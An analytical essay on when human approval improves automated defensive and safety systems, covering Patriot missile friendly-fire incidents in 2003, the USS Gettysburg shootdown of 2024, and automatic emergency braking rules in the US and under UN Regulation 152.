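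Frequent false alarms cause a different problem by reducing operators' trust in the system. Hawley and colleagues describe research showing that when people can choose whether to use an automatic system, their choice depends on how much they trust it, and that this trust recovers slowly after a failure. Drzymala and colleagues also mention Patriot operators turning off or ignoring alerts, and treat this as a possible sign that the operators do not understand the system's modes.

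Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If only 18% of alarms are real, as in the 2003 example, an operator who doubts each one will usually be right. But that doubt will also make the operator hesitate over a real missile. With the response times assumed above, one extra second of hesitation raises the share of responses that miss a three-second window from 19% to 53%. Under a veto, the system would still fire at the missile, but more of the operator's vetoes would come too late to save friendly aircraft.

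When false alarms are rare, operators get little practice in recognizing them. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong and each crew receives one recommendation a day. After 90 days, about 40% of crews will never have seen a wrong one. If one in ten were wrong, almost every crew would have seen several. Making a system more reliable therefore has a drawback, though usually one smaller than the benefit. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which automation failures did more harm when the automation had previously been more reliable. They also report that people outside the control loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to step in.

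Simulated false engagements could provide some of the missing practice. Even one rehearsal can help, as it did for the drivers who were a second faster at their second take-over, although a second attempt in an experiment is much easier than a real emergency months later. Simulators also cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, which they think would help more than further drill in procedures. That seems a sensible way to prepare for unknown faults, but their interviews did not test whether it works.

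### When a veto is worth having

A veto can also stop shots that should go ahead. Suppose operators stop 32% of false engagements and 5% of correct ones (both rates are invented). Over the two false and nine correct engagements of 2003, they would on average have prevented 0.64 false engagements (2 × 0.32) and let 0.45 missiles through (9 × 0.05).

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the harm each error does. Let *s* be the share of false engagements that operators stop and *w* the share of correct ones. *F* is again the expected harm from a false engagement, and *L* is the loss that firing at a real missile would have prevented, which is *K* × *M* in the earlier calculations. The veto is worth having when:

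*F* / *L* > (*w* / *s*) × (correct engagements / false engagements)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.70. The veto therefore pays if a false engagement is at least 0.70 times as bad as a missed missile. The same operators would be much more useful, or much less, at other base rates:

| Engagements the system would carry out | Veto pays if a false engagement is at least |
| --- | --- |
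| 9 correct, 41 false | 0.03 times as bad as a missed missile |
| 9 correct, 2 false | 0.70 times as bad |
| 99 correct, 1 false | 15.5 times as bad |

The earlier example from Iraq counted only lives, with *F* at 1.6 and *L* at 24. With two false engagements and nine correct ones, the veto would save one life in the air but lead to about 11 deaths on the ground. With 41 false engagements, it would save 21 lives and still lead to about 11 deaths. If the aircraft at risk were airliners and *F* were 240, the veto would be worth having in both cases, but it would still not be worth having in the heavy attack.

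Vetoing more engagements can make the outcome worse. In the signal-detection model, these operators' impressions of real and false threats are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. If they became suspicious enough to stop half of the false engagements, they would also stop about 12% of the correct ones. Over the same 11 engagements, they would on average prevent 1.0 false engagement and let 1.08 missiles through. If both errors did equal harm, this veto would be slightly worse than no veto.

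If time pressure only makes some operators too late to veto, they stop fewer false and correct engagements in the same proportion, and the break-even point stays at 0.70. If it also worsens their judgment, so that they stop 20% of false engagements and 10% of correct ones, the break-even point rises to 2.25.

A designer can reduce this pressure by making the system wait before firing, but the wait may cause it to miss missiles. If it misses 5% of those that operators leave it free to engage, this adds 0.43 missed missiles to the 0.45 that the operators let through and raises the break-even point from 0.70 to about 1.4. The harm from waiting depends on the time available. A six-second wait for a veto uses about a tenth of the 59 seconds that the time budget left for a decision against the slower missile, and nearly half of the 12.7 seconds it left against the faster one.

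## Moving to manual engagement after friendly fire

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British aircraft. American commanders then added a step meant to let people stop the system from firing. Eleven days later, despite this step, Patriot destroyed an American aircraft. The military withdrew the batteries' authority to fire and, over the following years, moved Patriot towards manual engagement. In 2024, a U.S. Navy cruiser shot down a friendly fighter on its captain's decision, which suggests that human control does not always prevent friendly fire.

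### Trust in the automatic mode

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, Patriot had the mode because the Safeguard logic was available and because a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. His early studies suggested that the logic was too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) to use against aircraft. It also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement while the computer was running it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk.

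Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system and reduced the training and experience of its crews.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, describes how operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. Instead, Patriot's culture encouraged crews to engage early and to trust the system "without question".

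The confidence had some basis. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But a record of hits only shows how rarely a system misses threats. It is weak evidence of how often the system will mistake an aircraft for a missile, and in 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

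Patriot crews in that war were deployed to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They had no general air-defence role, so a friendly aircraft was in danger mainly if Patriot misidentified it as a missile.

### The Tornado and the question of who fired

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis on the accident, describes how a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March 2003. The aircraft was one of two Tornados returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Its crew had checked that their identification friend or foe (IFF) switches were in the correct positions. As they began their descent towards Ali Al Salem airbase, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an IFF query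 and got no reply. At 23:48 a Patriot missile hit the Tornado, killing both crew members. British investigators later presumed that the aircraft's IFF equipment had failed.

Accounts differ on whether an operator or the automatic system launched the missile. McCarthy writes that the Patriot crew launched it in self-defence, which suggests that an operator ordered the launch. Hawley traces the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. He also writes that the measures taken afterwards allowed the system to "remain" in that mode, which implies that at least some batteries were already using it. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic" but does not say which mode this battery was in.

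McCarthy's account is the most specific, since the other two describe Patriot units in general. But "the crew launched" could be loose wording for a crew who let an automatic launch go ahead, so the evidence does not settle the question.

If an operator ordered the shot, manual engagement was already in use and did not save the Tornado. If the computer fired, requiring an order would have helped only if the operator had a reason to refuse. According to Hawley, the battery crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The computer had labeled the track a missile, no IFF reply contradicted the label, and the crew had reason to think that they were the target. They may also have had little outside help. The Defense Science Board found that a battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters and that even this link was sometimes weak.

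How a person reached the decision to fire may matter more than whether a person gave the order. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a firing decision based on conscious problem-solving, as opposed to uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. By this definition, an operator who fires only because the screen shows a missile has no more control than one who watches the launcher fire by itself. This standard is demanding and hard to enforce, because an operator who reasons through the decision presses the same button as one who accepts the recommendation uncritically.

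The Tornado's loss also shows why each class of threat needs its own base rate. None of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war was against a real anti-radiation missile. Nobody could be sure of this beforehand, but commanders who expected very few such missiles could have required stronger evidence before firing at a target classified as one, without slowing the defence against ballistic missiles.

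The Defense Science Board reports that an American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery during the same war, after the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system. No change to Patriot's engagement mode could have prevented this. The aircrew presumably made the decision to fire, so automatic fire was not the only source of friendly fire in that campaign.

### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, some units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still track and classify objects but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before an engagement.

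On 2 April, radar interference caused Patriot to track a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

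The interceptor was designed to destroy a missile by hitting it directly, and it switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position. There was no missile, but the seeker detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

The standby step looked like a requirement for consent, but it worked differently:

| Arrangement | What a person must do | What the system may then fire at |
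| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic mode, launchers ready | Nothing | Any track that meets its conditions |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Return a launcher to ready | Any track that meets its conditions |
| Manual engagement | Order a shot at a particular track | That track only |

In manual engagement, an operator can prepare the launchers and still refuse to fire. Under the standby arrangement, an order to prepare them was also an order to fire. The arrangement also split the relevant knowledge between the battalion, where the director gave the order, and the batteries, where the mode was set.

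In the earlier example of a classifier that raised 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones, suppose a director returned the launchers to ready at every alarm as a precaution. If each track still met the firing conditions, the system would fire all 50 times. The standby step would prevent a false engagement only if the director doubted the alarm enough to leave the launchers on standby, or if the track disappeared first. The step also made it more likely that a real missile would get through, because someone had to give the order in time.

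Engineers later replaced the practice with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This gave commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003.

#### The chance to abort

The tactical director could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

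Hawley's objection has some force. To abort, the director first had to realise that an order he saw as preparation had launched a missile. He then had to recognise that the target was false while his display showed a ballistic missile. Both steps used up time he had for an override. The board may have been right that the evidence was available, but he may not have had time to find and understand it before the interceptor arrived.

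Hawley's accounts of the initial error differ slightly. In 2007 and 2011 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he described a false track that matched no real object. The difference affects the remedy, because an IFF reply can correct a misclassification, but with a false track there may be no aircraft to reply, and the lack of a reply would seem to confirm the threat.

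### The Air Force takes over the decision

Patriot units operate under Air Force control in a war. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force no longer let them engage anything, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot. This was a strict form of manual engagement, in which the person who had to approve was outside the battery. Hawley writes that it effectively removed Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to request permission to engage a ballistic missile.

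This restriction was never tested during the war, because no more ballistic missiles arrived that Patriot needed to engage, and it did not fire again. All nine of its successful or probably successful engagements therefore took place in roughly the first two weeks. At the same rate, about ten more missiles would have arrived in the rest of the 30 days that the Defense Science Board counted.

Suppose the controllers had answered too late for half of these ten missiles but had refused every false engagement. The restriction would have left about five missiles unopposed and saved about two friendly aircraft. That would have been worthwhile only if a false engagement did more than 2.25 times as much harm as a missed missile. Someone who gives more weight to alliances and to aircrews' trust in their own side could accept that ratio. But the decision turned out well because Iraq stopped firing,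 which the Air Force could not have counted on.

The restriction outlasted the war. As of 2017, the Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots, according to Hawley.

### New controls and training

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control. Its full report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote an unclassified recommendation that Patriot should move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. The board also wanted training scenarios that were confusing and contained "unbriefed surprises". Its published summary recommends better sharing of information between air-defence systems, which would give operators more evidence for the decisions they would now control.

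The Army made its own inquiries. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

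Hawley's team identified two main causes. Designers had automated functions without considering what this left for the operators to do, and crews had relied on the automation too much. The team did not put most of the blame on the crews, because these problems went back to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. According to Armed Forces Journal, the team recommended giving operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed.

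The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps its most important change. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees learned to query the system to check its classification and identification of a track.

Another proposal changed who made the decision. Two people in a van had been running engagements, and the Army tested a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center that could take over from them. Hawley compared it with the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. Members of a larger team can combine more information and correct one another's mistakes, but they need time to communicate. Hawley noted that the Army would have to show that the new arrangement was fast enough.

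#### The same errors in later tests

Around 2006, the Army ran a test with the new coordination center and new software intended to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley, an evaluator in the test, reports that friendly-fire engagements were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that had led to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

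These results are a warning, but the changes may still have had some effect. Hawley gives no count of engagements or errors, so readers cannot tell whether the error rate fell. He also found that the crews in the 2006 test were not trained well enough, and warned that poor preparation undermines a test's validity. The new controls might have worked better with better-prepared crews. However, his own laboratory had recommended some of the changes, which makes his unfavourable verdict more credible.

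Training was harder to change. The laboratory and the air-defence school demonstrated a course based on deliberate practice, with difficult cases and expert instructors. The results were positive, but in the following years the Army mainly gave units new training equipment and did little to adopt the teaching method, according to Armed Forces Journal. Operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, yet the Army's personnel system usually moves them to other jobs sooner. The Pentagon's director of operational testing also concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

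Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If he is right, requiring an order for each shot can be a formality. An operator who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one will either approve everything, which gives the same result as automatic mode, or refuse some shots more or less at random.

### Why Hawley still wants automatic fire

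Hawley writes that Patriot clearly needs a high level of automation to defend against many ballistic missiles arriving together, because operators who had to take part in each engagement could be overwhelmed. Adding operators would help only if they could divide the tracks between them without consulting one another. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the system too little may interfere with engagements it needs to carry out quickly.

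One compromise is to allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and to require human consent for everything else. Ballistic missiles leave less time for a decision, and their paths are usually distinctive. But this rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the launchers that fired were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. The compromise relies mainly on correct classification, which had failed in that case, so it would need an additional condition, such as confirmation of the track by a separate sensor.

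Another option is to use manual engagement in quiet periods and automatic mode during a mass attack. The rule for when a veto is worth having supports this. But someone has to recognise when the attack starts, switch to automatic mode, and switch back afterwards. The F/A-18 was lost during such a change, when the director's order switched the launchers from being unable to fire to firing automatically. A safer design would show the director, before the change took effect, which tracks the system was about to engage.

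### USS Gettysburg

The Navy already had the kind of command team that the Army wanted for Patriot. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser with a combat information center, was responsible for the air defence of the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December local time (late on 21 December UTC), the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

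The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. Investigators held the captain primarily responsible and called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The published accounts do not specify the Aegis setting, but they consistently describe the shots as a commander's decision, so the incident is a reasonable test of what happens when a person decides whether to fire.

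#### A fault the watch team did not know about

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. It had no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched that day, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors to object, Marine Corps Times reports.

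The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the display and replies that the system did not match to the right tracks. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

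A change of watch made this more dangerous. The sailors who took over did not know that the IFF system was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). They therefore misunderstood several things at once:

| What people aboard believed | What was true |
| --- | --- |
| All friendly aircraft had landed | At least three were still in the air |
| IFF was working | It was failing intermittently |
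| Link 16 was giving a reliable picture | It had been degraded for weeks |
| The approaching tracks were anti-ship missiles | They were Super Hornets preparing to land |

A hidden fault in a ship's IFF equipment makes a missing reply weaker evidence that a track is a missile. Suppose that before an IFF check, the odds that a track is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft are 1 to 10, and that a missile never replies. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, silence raises the odds to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of a missile. If the faulty equipment loses half of all friendly replies, silence raises the odds to only 1 to 5, or 17%. A crew that does not know about the fault would still estimate the chance at 91%.

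Moving the decision to a person does not correct an error caused by a wrong assumption, since a computer with the same assumption would make the same error. A warning about the fault would help either. A person would have to get the warning from the display or the handover between watches. An automatic system could treat a failed IFF self-test as a reason not to fire without a person's approval.

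Navy officials told reporters that they had found the IFF fault across the fleet, not just on the Gettysburg, and had since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis, TWZ reports. Investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that his team had failed to help him regain an accurate picture of the situation.

#### Five minutes without a hold-fire order

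The pilot and weapons officer of the Super Hornet that was hit saw the missile leave the cruiser. They first thought it was aimed at a drone, and ejected after it turned towards them. Another crew, behind them on approach to the carrier, saw the explosion and then a second missile. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the aircraft.

Members of the strike group had noticed the mistake by then. At 23:25, the group's legal adviser saw friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who was apparently on the strike group's staff, did not order the ship to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times.

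The two shots were about a minute apart, so an order that took five minutes came far too late to prevent either. Even an immediate order might have been too late for the aircraft that was hit. The second shot was easier to stop, and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped it. The delay also left a third Super Hornet at risk. The cruiser was tracking it but did not fire on it.

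It is unclear whether anyone overrode the second missile in flight. The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact. The aircrew saw its motor burn out and then the missile explode in the water, which does not show whether someone aborted it or it missed.

Lack of time does not fully explain what went wrong. Investigators concluded that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, but in this case the misunderstanding about which aircraft were still flying developed over the evening, and several people could have corrected it before the captain had to decide.

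The Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Forceful backup means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague seems about to make a mistake. Two operators in a Patriot van can provide it only for each other, whereas a cruiser has a whole team. But the size of the team may have made each member more likely to assume that somebody else had checked.

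### What an operator's order adds

Under manual engagement, a battery holds its fire if nobody acts, instead of engaging automatically. If the tactical director's batteries had needed an order for each track, his instruction to prepare would not have been enough to destroy the F/A-18. Someone would also have had to approve a shot at the false missile. They might have done so, but they would have had another chance to find the error.

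Manual engagement gives operators a chance to reject false alarms, but how much this helps depends on whether they have evidence the computer lacks. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 41 friendly aircraft. If operators see only its label and reject one false alarm in ten, about 37 aircraft remain in danger. If operators with the same authority also have a reliable flight plan or position report that lets them reject nine in ten, only about four remain in danger.

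Manual engagement does not fix a faulty IFF system or data link, or a handover that leaves out what the previous watch team knew. It can hide these problems, because commanders may regard a person's approval as an independent check when that person is reading the same faulty display. The captain of the Gettysburg had authority over his ship's missiles, but his picture of the airspace was wrong.

One could object that the Gettysburg incident was a single failure in a long campaign. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Marine Corps Times, and experienced captains had decided many of the shots fired in response. Two false engagements look few beside that number, particularly compared with Patriot's two out of eleven in 2003, and this is some evidence in favour of human decisions.

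The comparison is rough, though. The figure of 200 counts attacks, not American shots, and the ships may not have used the same settings throughout. They also had different sensors from Patriot and often more time. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that each kind of crew saw and did not fire on, in similar conditions and with the mode recorded for every engagement.

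## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to monitor the road ahead, and brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. Its effects are much better documented than those of automatic firing by defensive weapons, because police and insurers record the crashes of millions of cars with and without AEB. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to nearly all their American models, and by the end of 2023 each had it on at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

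### Warning, partial braking and full braking

Most systems act in stages as the time to collision (distance to the obstacle divided by closing speed) falls. A sound and a light warn the driver first. The car then brakes gently, which slows it and alerts the driver, and finally it brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose a car with illustrative settings approaches a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h. It warns the driver when the time to collision is 2.6 seconds, brakes partially, at 4 m/s², from 1.6 seconds and brakes fully, at 9 m/s², from 0.6 seconds. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at 60 km/h. Without the partial braking, it would hit at 78 km/h. If the driver brakes fully 1.55 seconds after the warning, a typical reaction time for an unexpected signal, the car still hits the obstacle, but at 39 km/h. With the same settings, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time even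 if the driver does nothing.

Partial braking is a compromise between braking too late and braking unnecessarily. It starts while the evidence of a hazard is still uncertain, and if there is no hazard, the car loses only a little speed.

The driver can usually override the braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard. Designers treat these actions as signs that the driver has seen the danger and has a plan. But a driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake gives the same signal, and may cancel the automatic braking when it is badly needed.

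### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*² / (2*a*) to stop. Dividing this by *v* gives the time to collision at which braking must begin:

last moment to brake = *v* / (2*a*)

To steer round the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by a distance *y*. With a constant sideways acceleration *s*, it moves ½*st*² in time *t*, so:

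last moment to steer = √(2*y* / *s*)

The second formula does not contain the car's speed. If the car can brake at 9 m/s², must move 1.8 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 7 m/s², steering can always wait until 0.72 seconds before the collision. The last moment to brake comes earlier as speed rises:

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if braking waits for the last moment to steer |
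| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.72 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.72 s | 13 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.72 s | 52 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.72 s | 73 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 2.01 s | 0.72 s | 104 km/h |

The last moment when braking can prevent a collision and the last moment when steering can prevent it coincide at about 46 km/h. Below that speed, the car can wait until it is too late for the driver to steer clear, and still stop in time. Only braking can prevent the collision by then, so there is little risk that the car will brake for a driver who was about to swerve.

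At 100 km/h, a car must start braking 0.8 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer around an obstacle if it is to stop in time. During that interval, the sensors may be unable to distinguish an inattentive driver from one who is about to change lanes. Waiting until the last chance to steer prevents some false braking, but if the driver doesn't steer, the car hits the obstacle at 73 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car can wait that long and still stop in time.

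Ordinary overtaking causes less trouble than these figures suggest, because the formula uses closing speed. A car at 100 km/h behind one at 80 km/h is closing at only 20 km/h and can wait to brake until 0.3 seconds before it would hit. The conflict is worst with stationary objects on fast roads, such as the end of a traffic jam. The sensors also have to distinguish these from harmless ones, such as overhead signs and metal plates in the road.

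The calculation assumes a skilful swerve on a dry road. A driver who turns more gently, at 3 m/s², has to start 1.1 seconds before the predicted impact, which raises the crossover speed to 71 km/h. On a wet road that allows braking at 5 m/s² and steering at 4 m/s², the crossover speed falls to 34 km/h, and braking from 100 km/h must start 2.8 seconds before the predicted impact. Brakes also take a few tenths of a second to build force, so a real system has to decide earlier than the table shows.

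False braking mainly endangers people in the cars behind. If a car brakes at 9 m/s² for one second for no reason, and the driver behind starts to brake at 6 m/s² after 1.55 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by about 16 m. At 100 km/h, a driver following half a second behind has only 14 m and would hit the car in front. If the false braking were only 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²), the gap would shrink by 3 m.

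### The American standard

The U.S. standard for AEB in cars and light trucks is FMVSS 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024. The regulation, published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires AEB to work for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. In tests, which use lower speeds, a car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately.

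In that second test, a robot brakes at 0.4 g one second after the warning. The robot alone could stop the car from 100 km/h in time only if the warning came about 4.5 seconds before the collision. Drivers would find such early warnings a nuisance, so the car will probably have to add its own braking.

The pedestrian tests include darkness and a child who walks out from behind two parked cars. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 m from the test car's centre line, and the child, moving at 5 km/h, covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h needs the last 0.8 seconds for braking, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to detect the child, recognise the danger and build up brake pressure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, calculated a margin of only 0.35 seconds for one version of this test. NHTSA later corrected the layout, which had been too strict for very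 narrow cars.

Two tests check for false braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. AEB may not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's braking.

The standard sets no time at which braking must start. In its 2024 reply to objections from carmakers, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA declined to define an "imminent" collision and left timing and brake force to the manufacturers. But the requirement to avoid contact at 80 km/h limits how late braking can start. In the example above, even a car with perfect brakes must start braking half a second before the last moment when steering could avoid the collision.

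Manufacturers are not allowed to give drivers a switch that turns AEB off, except in police vehicles. AEB may switch off when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive or a towing mode, or when another system that would interfere with it is active. It normally comes back on each time the car starts. These rules cover switching AEB off in advance. The tests barely cover overriding it in the moment, because the procedure requires releasing the accelerator within half a second of the warning and keeping the steering almost straight.

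### UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152, in force since 2020, applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries. It asks for much less at high speed:

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds at which AEB must respond to a vehicle ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Stopped vehicle, driver does not brake | No contact at up to 80 km/h | No contact at up to 40 km/h; impact at up to 35 km/h allowed from 60 km/h |
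| Failed test runs | None allowed | Up to 10% allowed |
| Switch for the driver | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, but needs at least two deliberate actions |

The UN limits are close to what a car could achieve if it did not brake until the last moment when the driver could steer clear. By the formulas above, such a car would stop in time from 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it would hit at 28 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore meet the UN rule while leaving almost every avoidable collision to the driver until swerving is no longer possible, which the American rule does not permit.

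Regulation 152 also requires that the driver be able to interrupt the warning and the braking by a positive action, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. When the danger can be foreseen, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. That minimum is shorter than most drivers' reaction times, so the warning often serves mainly as notice that the car is about to brake.

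The European Union has required AEB that responds to other vehicles in all new cars since July 2024, and AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

### The dispute over false braking

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its rule in 2024, arguing that it would cause more false braking and more rear-end collisions. Toyota's argument follows from the steering calculation. AEB has to act earlier at high speed, and engineers can design a system to account for curves and parked cars but not to predict what another driver intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often stop or change direction to avoid a car.

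NHTSA called these arguments largely speculative because the carmakers had submitted no data on how much false braking would increase. The agency had no such data either. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false braking would be as frequent under the new rule as in existing cars, and it relied on benefits 17 to 21 times the costs to outweigh any error.

The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. If Americans buy about 15 million new cars and light trucks a year, extra false braking would have to injure roughly one person for every 600 vehicles, over those vehicles' lifetimes, to offset the injuries prevented. The carmakers offered no evidence of harm on that scale. But the assumption that the rate of false braking would stay the same is hard to defend for fast roads, where the rule requires cars to brake sooner than many do now.

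Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing impacts of up to 10 km/h in the tests. NHTSA estimated that, for pedestrians, this would lead each year to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and one more death. The change would do little to reduce false braking, because a car travelling at 50 km/h that is allowed to hit an obstacle at 10 km/h can start braking only 0.43 m later, which gives it 0.03 seconds more sensor data.

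The carmakers had a better argument about variability. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes 0.15 seconds after the last moment at which it could stop in time, it hits the obstacle at 20 km/h. Since a single contact counts as a failure, manufacturers have to make cars brake earlier on average, which makes false braking more likely.

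NHTSA refused requests to allow several attempts at each test, with five passes out of seven, for example, counting as success. Requiring a pass on every run is demanding, because a car that passes 98% of runs would have only a 45% chance of completing 40 runs without a failure. Five out of seven would be very lenient, however, because a car that failed one run in five would still pass each test 85% of the time.

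The two sides also disagreed about who should deal with false braking once cars are on the road. NHTSA prefers investigations and recalls because false braking has too many causes for a fixed set of tests. The Alliance thought it unfair to recall cars for a side effect of the rule, and compared the problem to early airbags that inflated too forcefully. NHTSA replied that those airbags had to inflate forcefully to pass the test, whereas no test requires a car to brake unnecessarily. This is true of a car that brakes for a steel plate, but less convincing when the driver was about to change lanes, because a car that must be able to stop from 80 km/h has to start braking before it can tell whether the driver will do so.

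### Amendments and delays, 2024 to 2026

NHTSA's reply of November 2024 clarified the warning signals and the pedestrian test but kept the main requirements. On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and in February the court suspended the case at the government's request, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) moved the effective date of the November amendments to 20 March 2025 but did not change the compliance date for cars.

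NHTSA (2025) also postponed adding four driver-assistance technologies, including AEB for pedestrians, to the government's car safety ratings. The change now takes effect with 2027 models, one model year later than planned.

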